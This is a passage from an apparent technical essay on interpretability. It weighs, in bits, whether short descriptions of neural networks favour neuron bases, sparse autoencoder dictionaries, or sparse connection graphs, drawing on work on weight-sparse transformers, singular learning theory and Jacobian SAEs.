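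The original dictionary takes 153.6 million bits. The SAE saves 3,971 bits per token compared with sending raw activations, so it offsets the dictionary after about 38,700 tokens. But this compares a lossy code with a lossless one. An ideal code for uncorrelated activations, with the same error as the SAE, takes only 1,473 bits per token. Compared with that code, the SAE saves just 68 bits per token and needs about 2.2 million tokens to offset its dictionary, or about 414,000 with unordered names. If the activations are correlated, an ideal code could be shorter than the SAE's, and the SAE would then never offset its dictionary.

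Language models are trained on far more than a few million tokens, so Ayonrinde and colleagues' assumption easily holds if the message covers a training set. It does not hold if the message covers only 10,000 tokens, because the dictionary then adds 15,360 bits per token, about eleven times as many as the code.

### A receiver who already has the network

Someone who wants an explanation of a network often has its weights, and the weights contain a dictionary, so the receiver need not start with nothing, as we have assumed so far. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, each neuron in a transformer's MLP adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream, the running total that all layers read from and write to. These vectors are in the weights, so a sender who describes the residual stream with neurons can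 name the neurons without sending any directions. With an SAE, the sender must also send the directions, because the receiver doesn't have them.

GPT-2's first eight layers contain 24,576 neurons, almost exactly as many as the SAE has entries, so naming one takes 14.6 bits in either case. The neurons can therefore have a higher active count than the SAE and still give a shorter message, by an amount that depends on how much text the message covers:

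| Tokens described | Bits per token for the SAE's dictionary | Active neurons that take as many bits as the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15,360 | 777 |
| 100,000 | 1,536 | 136 |
| 1,000,000 | 154 | 72 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.15 | 65 |

The comparison assumes equal error. It also leaves out what the attention layers and the input token add to the residual stream, which would take more bits to describe in the neuron code.

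Neurons avoid the bits for a dictionary, but this is an advantage only if the receiver can look up the network's weights and will not run or train anything. A person reading an explanation is roughly in that position. A receiver who also has the text can run the network, so there is nothing left to send. One who also has the training data could rebuild the SAE by rerunning the program that trained it. A program of a thousand 40-character lines takes 320,000 bits, far fewer than the dictionary's 153.6 million. Description length counts bits and ignores computing time, so it gives no reason to exclude these shortcuts.

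### How many neurons a description needs

A dictionary that adds nothing to the description length is still of little use if the description has to list too many of its entries. Researchers long assumed that neurons had this problem, but recent results are more favourable to them, at least for narrow tasks. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. A circuit here is a small set of units that is enough to produce one behaviour, in this case choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are" instead of "the parents is".

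Researchers ranked a model's neurons by their estimated effect on its choice between a correct and an incorrect verb, using 300 pairs of sentences, and kept the highest-ranked neurons as the circuit. On 40 other pairs, they set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. They also removed the circuit and checked that the preference disappeared. A circuit of about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, which made it about as sparse as circuits made of SAE features.

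Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse for two reasons. First, they used the MLP's output, which mixes the contributions of all the neurons, instead of the separate activations. Switching to the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they used the usual method of estimating each unit's effect. Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by replacing it with a more accurate method that needs only one backward pass through the model instead of ten.

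The model has 458,752 neurons. If the circuit may use any of them at any of five token positions, naming 200 takes about 2,980 bits, once for the whole task. The SAEs in the comparison have eight times as many entries per layer as the residual stream has dimensions, or about a million over all 32 layers. Naming 200 of those at the same positions takes only slightly more, about 3,220 bits. Describing their directions adds 6.6 million bits at 8 bits per number, and describing the whole dictionary takes 34 billion. For one narrow task, it would be hard for any learned dictionary to save enough bits elsewhere to offset this.

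A sparse set of neurons can still have many connections. When Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 most important neurons and removed connections between them, they needed roughly 100,000 connections to keep over 80 percent of the effect. Specifying which 100,000 connections to keep out of 500,000 takes about 361,000 bits, compared with about 10,300 bits to specify the 1,000 neurons, ignoring token positions.

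Agreement is also a single binary choice, and the test leaves the rest of the model running. Preserving all of a model's predictions takes far more neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. This model sends each token through a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. They removed the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations on each forward pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. This keeps 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts. Identifying the 320 takes about 1,615 bits, and recording their values at 7 bits each takes another 2,240.

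A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that this figure excludes an additional expert that is always on. With that expert included, the same rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons, or 12 percent if all the neurons are ranked together. The reply also reports that in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for the same 2.9 percent increase falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rises from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000.

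The number of active units affects description length more than the fraction that are active. Specifying which 286,000 of 1.33 million neurons are active takes about a million bits per token, only a quarter less than a plain list recording whether each neuron is active. Their values would add another two million bits. Using neurons saves the sender from transmitting a dictionary, but only once, while the larger number of active units adds bits to every token. A learned dictionary that took 100 billion bits and saved a million bits per token would make up for its own length after 100,000 tokens. Neurons therefore look best for describing a narrow behaviour or a short text, and the case for them weakens as the message covers more.

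### One neuron, several meanings

The main objection to neurons was the mixture of unrelated inputs that many of them respond to, not their number. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded for this reason that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

If a neuron has two equally common roles and the receiver needs to know which one it is playing, the sender has to add one bit at every use. Doubling the size of a dictionary also adds one bit to each name. Naming an active neuron and its role in a network of 25,000 such neurons therefore takes as many bits as naming an active entry in an SAE with 50,000 single-purpose entries. The neurons' directions still require no bits.

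Several studies from late 2026 suggest that this correction is small. Cammarata's October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 percent have two related jobs. Cammarata warns that the figures are preliminary and depend on where one draws the line between one job and two. The essay also reports that, in image models whose sizes spanned a factor of 300, the neurons of smaller models covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated ones. For example, a smaller model might have a single neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger model has several more specific neurons. This closely resembles feature splitting, except that the level of detail depends on the network's width instead of the size of an SAE.

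Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name John both when the text is about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. A receiver would need an extra bit to know which of these subjects activated the neuron, but not to know what the neuron contributed. They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing across most layers, so one set of labels might serve for the whole network.

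None of these studies bases its argument on description length. Arora and colleagues compare the number of units in a circuit, Tigges and colleagues test whether short descriptions in words predict when a neuron fires, and Cammarata, like Shone and Dunlap, is concerned with what neurons mean. Arora and colleagues come closest to the free-dictionary argument, as do Shone and Dunlap, when they observe that neurons need no additional training. But that saves computation, and the compute needed to train a dictionary doesn't determine how many bits it takes to send.

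Not everyone in the field has accepted neurons as the unit of analysis. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still describe the neuron basis as polysemantic and dictionary learning as a way to address this. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that in AlexNet, an older image model, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. AlexNet differs greatly from current language models, so this result does not directly contradict the newer ones.

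Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Part of the evidence is that VPD found fewer live subcomponents in the MLPs than there are neurons. If so, a learned dictionary could be smaller than the neuron basis, and the names of its active units could be shorter. But the description would still have to include the dictionary's directions, which the neuron basis does not require.

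### What the accounting does to the best size

A made-up but plausible set of SAEs shows how much the best dictionary size can depend on how description length is counted. In this example, all the SAEs reach the same error on GPT-2's activations, and each doubling of the dictionary reduces the number of active units by less than the previous doubling. The table gives bits per token, first for the code alone and then with the dictionary's bits spread over various amounts of text. The shortest description in each column is in bold.

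| Dictionary entries | L0 | Code alone | With dictionary, 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 75 | 1,546 | 1,623 | 1,553 | 1,546 |
| 25,000 | 65 | 1,405 | **1,558** | 1,420 | 1,406 |
| 50,000 | 59 | 1,334 | 1,641 | **1,365** | 1,337 |
| 100,000 | 56 | **1,322** | 1,937 | 1,384 | **1,328** |
| 200,000 | 55 | 1,354 | 2,582 | 1,476 | 1,366 |

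If only the bits for the code are counted, the best dictionary size is 100,000 entries. If the bits for the dictionary are also counted, the best size is 25,000 for a million tokens of text, and it doubles with each tenfold increase in text until it reaches 100,000 at 100 million tokens. Under either count, the best size is not the one with the fewest active units. With plenty of text, neighbouring sizes also differ little. At 100 million tokens, 50,000 entries take less than 1 percent more bits than 100,000, so a slightly different code for the values could reverse their order.

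The network's design already fixes the number of neurons, so the researcher chooses only how many to list. At 10,000 tokens, the total is about 9,200 bits per token even with the smallest dictionary in the table. A sender could list more than 400 active neurons with the same number of bits.

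## Whether a short description favours a sparse graph

In the two-layer example, Basis B's wiring took fewer bits because 99.5 percent of its possible connections were missing. But other regularities can also shorten a description of weights. Suppose 1,000 inputs feed 1,000 outputs, which allows a million connections, and every number takes 8 bits.

| Map | Connections present | What the sender transmits | Bits |
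|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 1,000,000 | Every weight | 8,000,000 |
| Sparse | 10,000 | Positions and weights of the connections | 160,800 |
| Rank 10 | 1,000,000 | Ten pairs of vectors | 160,000 |
| Circulant | 1,000,000 | One row | 8,000 |

The sparse map takes about 80,800 bits for the positions of its connections and 80,000 for their weights. The rank-10 map is the sum of ten rank-one matrices, each described by 2,000 numbers. In a circulant matrix, every row is the row above it shifted one place, so the receiver can rebuild the matrix from one row. A filter that slides around a ring of sensors has a matrix of this kind.

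The rank-10 map has a hundred times as many connections as the sparse map, yet its description is slightly shorter. The circulant map also has every connection, but its description takes only 8,000 bits. A sparse map would need to have only about 385 connections to match that, which would leave most of the inputs unconnected. Low rank and sparsity can also conflict. A map that copies each input to a different output has only 1,000 connections, but its rank is 1,000, the highest possible, so it would be as complicated as an arbitrary matrix by the measure of simplicity that Braun and colleagues use in APD.

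One code can cover all four schemes, because two extra bits are enough to identify which one the sender is using. The shortest description then uses whichever regularity saves the most bits. A code can also favour sparsity from the start. The code that Gauderis and colleagues suggest for human readers, for example, might give shorter descriptions to sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical components. The preference for sparse graphs is then partly an assumption about people, so a short total is weak evidence for that preference.

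### Adding units can make a dense map sparse

A defender of sparse graphs can reply that the dense maps in the table can be rewritten as sparse graphs. With ten extra units between the inputs and outputs, the rank-10 map needs only 20,000 connections instead of a million. Each middle unit has 1,000 incoming and 1,000 outgoing connections, and the weights take the same 160,000 bits as before. Danhofer and colleagues' theorem gives a more general version of this reply, since it shows that every efficiently computable function can be built from parts with few inputs each.

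However, sparsity then depends on which units the researcher allows. Any matrix can be written as a rotation, then a rescaling of each coordinate, then another rotation. If the rotated coordinates count as units, every map in the table has at most 1,000 connections, including the unstructured one. But describing the unstructured map still takes the original million free numbers, 999,000 for the two rotations and 1,000 for the scaling factors.

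Description length is a better guide than a count of connections to which units a graph should include, because it counts the bits needed to define them. Suppose a language model represents 1,000 animals as points in a space of 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. A circuit that stores a fact about elephants has to read all 50 attributes, and its weights take 400 bits. If the graph also has a unit for each animal, the circuit needs only one connection, which takes 18 bits. Defining the animal units takes 50,000 weights, or 400,000 bits, so adding them shortens the description once the model has about 1,050 circuits that each store a fact about one animal. A circuit that depends only on size should still read that attribute directly, because reading it from the animal units would take 1,000 connections. The graph with the shortest description may therefore include both kinds of unit,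 even though either kind alone could represent the activations.

The circulant map also has a sparse version. A Fourier transform rewrites the inputs as a sum of waves, and a circulant map adjusts each wave separately. The fast Fourier transform computes the waves in stages, and for 1,000 inputs each unit in a stage needs only two or five connections. Transforming the inputs, adjusting the waves and transforming back takes about 43,000 connections.

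However, listing those connections and their weights would take about 1.1 million bits, compared with 8,000 for one row of the original matrix. The weights are complex numbers, so each takes 16 bits. The description is short only if the receiver already knows the formula for the transform's weights, so that only 1,000 independent numbers have to be sent. The number of connections would be 43,000 whether or not the weights followed a formula.

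Both regularities can occur in the same map. If each output depends on the inputs at five fixed distances from it, the map has 5,000 connections, and listing them takes about 85,400 bits. Specifying the five distances and their weights takes 83 bits. Convolutional layers in image networks have this structure, and their descriptions are short mostly because they use the same weights at every position.

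### A dense layer with a short explanation

These examples are linear, so units are easy to insert or merge. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that merging no longer works if each layer also replaces negative values with zero, so a chain of k layers with m units each may need all km² weights. They looked for a short explanation of a trained layer with this nonlinear step.

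The layer belongs to a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59. Its attention is fixed, so the computation of interest happens in the layer's 512 neurons. Each neuron receives a contribution from every possible input number and adds to the score of every possible answer. With one weight per connection, the layer has 60,416 weights, which take about 483,000 bits at 8 bits each.

Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, but had treated the neurons as a black box. Yip and colleagues found that nearly every neuron uses one main frequency for both its inputs and its outputs, and that the whole layer uses only four. They also found that the phase of each neuron's output wave is almost exactly twice the phase φ of its input wave. For inputs a and b, a neuron of frequency k therefore computes max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)), apart from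 a factor shared by all neurons of that frequency, and adds it to the score of answer c with a weight proportional to cos(kc + 2φ).

The phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying one rectangle under the curve:

∫ max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer.

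By a rough count, a sparse graph gives the largest saving in bits, but only if the units are waves instead of numbers. Each neuron then has two connections in and two out, for the sine and cosine of its frequency, and the 2,048 connections take about 17,400 bits, down from 483,000. The rule about phases relates the weights, so the sender needs only a frequency, a phase and a strength for each neuron, which take about 9,200 bits. Describing only the function, with an integral in place of the neurons, takes four frequencies and their strengths, or fewer than 50 bits.

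Yip and colleagues judged this short explanation by how little computation it takes to prove something about the layer with it, rather than by counting bits. By checking every input, they found that the sum over neurons differs from the integral by 3 to 5 percent, depending on the frequency. A much faster proof based on the explanation guarantees only an upper bound of 48 to 70 percent on this error. They attribute the gap to not yet knowing how to account for errors that cancel between neighbouring rectangles.

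Most of the pattern recurred when 151 networks were trained from different random starting points. In 100 of them, each neuron had the same main frequency for its inputs as for its outputs, and in 78 of those 100 the phase rule held well at all the main frequencies.

The explanation with one frequency per neuron leaves out a useful correction. The factor shared by the neurons is |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, so the integral gives weak scores for some pairs of inputs. A formula with this factor fitted the network's scores less well (R² of 0.86) than one without it (0.98). Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a second, much smaller wave in each neuron, usually at twice the main frequency, which raises the correct answer's score where the main wave is weak. Dropping each neuron's smallest wave components to shorten the description would have lost this correction.

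### Weights that need no bits

Another argument against counting connections is that description length also depends on how precisely the weights must be specified. Many networks are degenerate, meaning that many settings of their weights give the same outputs. The sender can transmit any setting that works, so the more settings work, the fewer bits it takes to specify one. If one setting in a thousand works, about ten bits are enough.

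Let V(ε) be the share of all settings whose loss is within ε of the best. Identifying one of them takes about −log2 V(ε) bits. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for degenerate models, shows that V(ε) shrinks roughly as ε^λ when ε is small. The number of bits is then approximately

λ × log2(1/ε) + a constant.

The number λ is called the learning coefficient. A weight that affects the loss in the usual quadratic way adds ½ to it, and a weight that has no effect adds nothing.

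Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use this result to extend MDL to neural networks. They prove that there is a two-part code whose length for n data points exceeds the ideal by λ log n, minus a smaller term in log log n, plus a bounded amount. If every weight matters, λ is half the number of weights, which gives Grünwald's ½ log2 n bits per parameter. The number of connections affects this excess only through λ.

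A dense network can have a short description. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) identifies several ways this can happen. One is that a layer's activations do not vary in every direction. If 1,000 activations always lie in an 800-dimensional subspace, each unit in the next layer has 200 directions in which its weights can change without any effect. With 1,000 such units, 200,000 of the million numbers that specify the weights need no bits, even if every connection is present. Weights can also change without effect when several neurons switch on for exactly the same inputs.

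Twice the learning coefficient gives what they call the effective parameter count. They measure loss by how far the altered network's outputs differ from the original's, and they let the count depend on the tolerance. In their example, a single weight w has the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. If c is 0.1, the second term dominates at tolerances well above 0.0001, and tightening the tolerance 16-fold takes one more bit. At much smaller tolerances the first term dominates, and the same tightening takes two bits. (The paper puts the change near ε = c^¼, but the two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴.)

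By the same reasoning, a sparse network need not have a short description. In a single layer whose inputs vary in all directions, every weight has to be accurate, including those that should be zero. Setting a weight to within 0.01 of 0 takes as many bits as setting it to within 0.01 of 0.37, so the learning coefficient is half a million for all four maps in the table. Urdshals and colleagues note that when every weight has to be accurate, the leading term is the same whatever data the network has to fit.

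Under this code, a missing connection saves bits only if it frees other weights to vary. For example, if all of a hidden unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value. Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) prove a link between some kinds of this freedom, called degeneracy, and sparse interactions between features. They propose a change of units that removes the freedom, and suggest that interactions between the new units are likely to be sparser. That would favour a sparse graph, but only in the new units.

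### Compressing trained models

Urdshals and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia, a family of open language models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and at many stages of training. They rounded each model's weights to evenly spaced levels and found the smallest number of levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. They estimated λ separately, by sampling weights near the trained values and measuring the average rise in loss.

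For a network with d weights, the theory predicts that each weight needs about (λ/d) × log2(1/ε) bits. Over a large part of training, the number of levels a model needed rose linearly with its estimated λ, with R² of about 0.98 or more.

This is good evidence that less degenerate models need more precise weights, but it does not confirm the exact formula. Under the formula, the logarithm of the number of levels, which is the number of bits, is proportional to λ. The reported linear relationship is instead between λ and the number of levels itself, though either relationship could look linear over a narrow range. The formula also holds for small tolerances, and 0.5 is a large increase in loss. Both λ and the number of levels rise during training, and plotting the levels against training steps gives similar curves. The true λ of these models is unknown, and Urdshals and colleagues warn that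 their estimates of it depend on the settings of the sampling method.

They also tried compressing the models by replacing weight matrices with low-rank approximations. Models with a higher λ mostly tolerated less of this compression, although the trend flattened late in training for the largest model. To test pruning, they removed randomly chosen attention heads and retrained the models for 1,000 steps, but the results were too irregular to compare with λ. Pruning was the closest test to removing connections, but it removed whole heads rather than individual weights. The experiments therefore don't show whether models with a short description can work with few connections.

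### The least that wiring can take

Degeneracy can reduce the number of bits needed to describe the weights, but only up to a limit. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) derives a lower bound by counting functions. Once the architecture is fixed, only the weights determine which function a network computes. If the network must be able to compute any function in a class of size F, the weights must contain at least log2 F bits for almost all of those functions. Otherwise a sender could encode any message as a choice of function, transmit the weights, and so compress messages that have no regularity.

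Their main example has inputs that are on or off, and each output reports whether two particular inputs are both on. With m inputs and m′ outputs in a fixed order, the number of possible functions is

F = (number of ways to choose m′ pairs out of m(m − 1)/2) × m′!

For 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, there are 499,500 pairs to choose from, and log2 F is about 18,930 bits. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, the bound falls to about 10,400 bits. Adler and Shavit also show that the ordered bound still grows in proportion to m′ log m′ when the network is allowed to be wrong on a fixed share of inputs, as long as that share is below one half.

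A sparse graph reaches this bound. Each output unit computes max(0, x + y − 1) from two inputs, so the sender only has to name that pair, which takes 18.9 bits per unit. The whole graph has 2,000 connections and takes about 18,930 bits. For almost every choice of pairs, no other kind of description can be noticeably shorter. This example is the strongest support for the view that short descriptions favour sparse graphs.

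The bound limits the number of bits, not the number of connections or neurons. At 8 bits per weight, a fully connected matrix only 49 units wide could hold 18,930 bits. Adler and Shavit construct networks that use superposition to compute the outputs with far fewer neurons than outputs, provided that only a few inputs are on at once. Their construction needs on the order of √m′ × log m′ neurons, but its weights take more bits than the bound, by a factor that grows as log m′. Superposition therefore reduces the number of neurons, but for almost all choices of pairs it cannot make the description shorter than the sparse list.

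Adler and Shavit stress that the bound does not apply to any particular function. If each output combines an input with its neighbour, the graph still has 2,000 connections, but a short sentence describes them all. If the outputs cover every pair in an agreed order, only one function is possible and the bound is zero, although the graph has 999,000 connections. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies dense circuits in a toy model of this every-pair problem. It reports that the model does not come close to the theoretical limits, because the researchers restricted the number of neurons but gave the model plenty of parameters. A trained network may therefore use many more bits than its function requires.

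### When the shortest description is a sparse graph

A short description favours a sparse graph only if listing the connections takes fewer bits than sending the full weight matrix. The more coarsely the weights are rounded, the more connections have to be missing for the list to be shorter. With 8-bit weights, slightly more than 1 percent is enough. With 1-bit weights, about 77 percent have to be missing, because specifying where a connection is takes more bits than its weight.

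Ruling out a regularity that gives a shorter description is harder. The pattern of connections must have no shorter rule behind it, and the weights must not repeat or follow a formula. The randomly chosen pairs in Adler and Shavit's example meet this condition. The sparse map in the table does too if its connections and weights are random, because such a matrix usually has a high rank and no repeated rows. For a trained network, researchers would have to compare the sparse description with low-rank, repeated and formula-based ones at the same error, because counting connections cannot rule these out. Even then, a regularity that nobody had thought of could give a shorter description.

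Describing the units can also take more bits than the sparse connections save. Suppose a network with 100 neurons per layer and two weight matrices computes the 1,000 outputs in superposition. Its dense weights take 160,000 bits. The sparse graph takes 18,930, but a receiver who wants to find the 1,000 input features in the network also needs their directions, which take 800,000 bits at 8 bits per number. The dense weights are then shorter for that receiver, unless the directions follow a rule or also help to describe other parts of the network. Networks trained with most of their weights at zero don't need these extra bits, because the units of the sparse graph are the neurons themselves.

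## What experiments with sparse connections show about description length

Networks trained to have few connections are the most direct test of whether sparse connections shorten a description. Researchers who train them mostly count connections or derivatives instead of bits, but their published numbers allow rough estimates of the number of bits.

### Training a transformer with mostly zero weights

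Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually lowered the number. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They limited the activations much less strictly, keeping a quarter of the values wherever they applied the limit.

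They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed each node outside the circuit at the node's average activation. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another detects which kind it is, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the string.

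Another circuit measures how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. It did so in both the sparse model and dense models of similar ability.

With the total number of weights fixed, removing more connections gave smaller circuits but made the models worse at predicting text. Making the models wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions. But wide sparse models run inefficiently on current chips, which are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability.

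### How many bits the sparse weights take

Gao and colleagues mention bits only in a footnote. They write that specifying which of a model's N weights are nonzero takes on the order of L0 log N bits, where L0 is the number of nonzero weights. One of the models they released, OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, has 0.4 billion weights. If one in 1,000 is nonzero, as in the sparsest models, identifying the 400,000 nonzero weights takes 4.6 million bits, and sending their values at 8 bits each takes 3.2 million. The total is 7.8 million bits, compared with 3.2 billion for a dense model of the same size.

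However, a dense model of that size would predict text much better, so the fair comparison is with a much smaller dense model that has the same loss. If the computation needed to run a model is proportional to its total number of weights, including zeros, the estimate of 100 to 1,000 times implies a dense model with 0.4 to 4 million weights. At 8 bits each, these take 3.2 to 32 million bits. The sparse model has the shorter description only if it needs less than about 412 times as much computation as the dense one, a threshold well inside the estimated range. With 4-bit weights, the threshold falls to about 260, because coarser rounding saves more bits on the dense model.

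The count so far leaves out one dense part of the sparse models. Gao and colleagues added a table with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns that adjusts each prediction according to the most recent token, so that the sparse weights would not have to store which tokens often follow each other. At 8 bits per entry, the table takes 33.6 million bits, more than four times as many as the sparse weights. The comparison doesn't change if the dense model has the same table, but a dense model without one has a shorter description than the sparse model across the whole range. So it is unclear whether sparse weights shorten the description at equal loss, even though they make the circuits much smaller.

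Making a sparse model wider can shorten its description. Doubling the total number of weights while keeping 400,000 nonzero lengthens the description by one bit per nonzero weight, or about 5 percent. If the wider model reaches the same loss with 6 percent fewer nonzero weights, its description is shorter than the original model's.

Sending the activations takes many bits. At a point in the network with 2,048 values, 512 are nonzero, and sending their positions, plus 7 bits for each value, takes about 5,240 bits per token, compared with 1,405 for the GPT-2 SAE. A receiver with the sparse weights and the text can compute the activations, so these bits matter only for a description that starts in the middle of the network, as in the example of Basis A and Basis B.

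Gao and colleagues found that limiting activations improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size up to a point, beyond which stricter limits made it worse. They also tested how well circuits perform when each node can take only two values. The results were noisy, but circuits from models with more nonzero weights were generally less affected by this restriction. Sparser connections may therefore require more bits for the value of each active unit.

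### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

The 16-fold reduction is in the number of connections, but Gao and colleagues choose circuits by deleting nodes. A receiver who already has the model therefore needs only a list of the remaining nodes, and can look up the connections between them. Two circuits with the same number of nodes take about the same number of bits to specify, even if one has far fewer connections because most of its model's weights are zero.

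Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories, measuring circuit size by the number of nodes. For two tasks about matching pronouns to names, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. For a third task, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less than in the pronoun tasks.

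Drori then checked whether the circuits described what the models did. In one test, a circuit had to predict "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman. The model had no reason to learn this nonsensical task, but pruning still found a circuit that was right more than 95 percent of the time. It used about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the ordinary pronoun task.

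Description length helps explain how a search over all the choices of nodes can create behaviour that the model doesn't have. The choice of nodes can hold far more information than the task requires. Choosing 30 nodes from a model's 10,000 takes about 291 bits. The prompts use only ten names, so a receiver who knows the names could learn all the answers from a table of about 34 bits, with ten bits for which answer goes with each name and 24 for the two possible answers.

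A second test used sentences in which a pronoun should match the gender of the first of two people. Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one man and one woman, where a circuit can also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The original model was right 81 percent of the time on sentences where both people had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on that shortcut. But many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that almost always failed on these same-gender sentences.

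Drori points out that these results count against the pruning method more than against sparse training. Drori also set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the simple pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. In the comments on the post, one of the researchers behind parameter decomposition suggested removing random or adversarially chosen sets of nodes, as VPD does with subcomponents.

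Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights rather than task circuits. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed in a large body of text. A language model then wrote short Python functions to describe those places, for example "the previous token is a quotation mark". A function passed if restoring the weight only where the function applied undid at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring it only everywhere else undid at most 25 percent. They repeated this test on ten new samples of text.

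In one of Gao and colleagues' models, 15 percent of the nonzero weights had reliable descriptions, as did 9.6 percent in a sparse model trained on stories. The figure was 1.5 percent for a dense model with the same architecture as the story model and 0.4 percent for Pythia-70m, which is also dense. Sparse weights are therefore easier to describe individually, although most still have no short description of this kind. The descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it does.

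The percentages are shares of very different totals. About 98 percent of the weights in the sparse story model are zero, so its dense counterpart has about 50,000 nonzero weights for every 1,000 in the sparse model. At the reported rates, 96 of the 1,000 have a reliable description, compared with 750 of the 50,000. The dense model has more describable weights in total, but it also has about 54 times as many weights that a sender could transmit only as unexplained numbers.

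### Sparse derivatives between features

Training a new model to be interpretable doesn't explain the models people already use. Gao and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one, using learned translations between their activations at each layer. *Sparse Weight Decomposition* rewrites a trained matrix as two sparse matrices and treats the coordinates between them as units. The decomposition shortens the description only if the new matrices have few enough nonzero entries. For a GPT-2 matrix with 2.36 million weights, the limit is about 1.37 million nonzero entries if 5 percent of the entries in the new matrices are nonzero, because each nonzero entry then takes 5.7 bits for its position as well as 8 for its value.

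Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, leave the model's weights as they are and look for features with sparse connections. They train two SAEs together, one on the inputs of an MLP and one on its outputs. For each pair of active features, they calculate how much a small change in the input feature would change the output feature. The table of these derivatives is called the Jacobian. Each SAE keeps 32 active features per token, so at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 derivatives can be nonzero. The training loss is

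input error + output error + (λ/1,024) × Σ |derivative|,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In Pythia-410m, setting λ to about 0.5 greatly reduced the share of derivatives larger than 0.01 and made the model's predictions from the reconstructed activations only slightly worse than with ordinary SAEs. In a smaller model, reconstruction got worse when λ rose above 1, almost entirely in the SAE for the outputs. Automatic ratings of feature interpretability stayed about the same. The penalty makes derivatives small but not exactly zero, so the number of remaining connections depends on the threshold used to count them.

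Farnik and colleagues repeated the experiment on networks whose weights they had randomized. The derivatives were always sparser in the trained networks, and the penalty produced a larger relative improvement there. This is good evidence that the method finds something the network has learned. Ordinary SAEs did less well on a similar check in an earlier study, where their features received about the same interpretability ratings in random networks as in trained ones.

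Sparse connections can shorten the description of each token's derivatives without shortening the whole description, which also includes the SAEs' dictionaries. If a tenth of the 1,024 derivatives for a token are large enough to keep, identifying these 102 connections and giving their values at 8 bits each takes about 1,290 bits, compared with 8,192 for all the derivatives. But each SAE for Pythia-410m has 65,536 features, and describing the feature directions of both SAEs takes 1.07 billion bits, compared with 67 million for the MLP's roughly 8.4 million weights. For the whole description to be shorter, the dictionaries would have to be useful for describing other parts of the network too, or the savings would have to accumulate over a lot of text.

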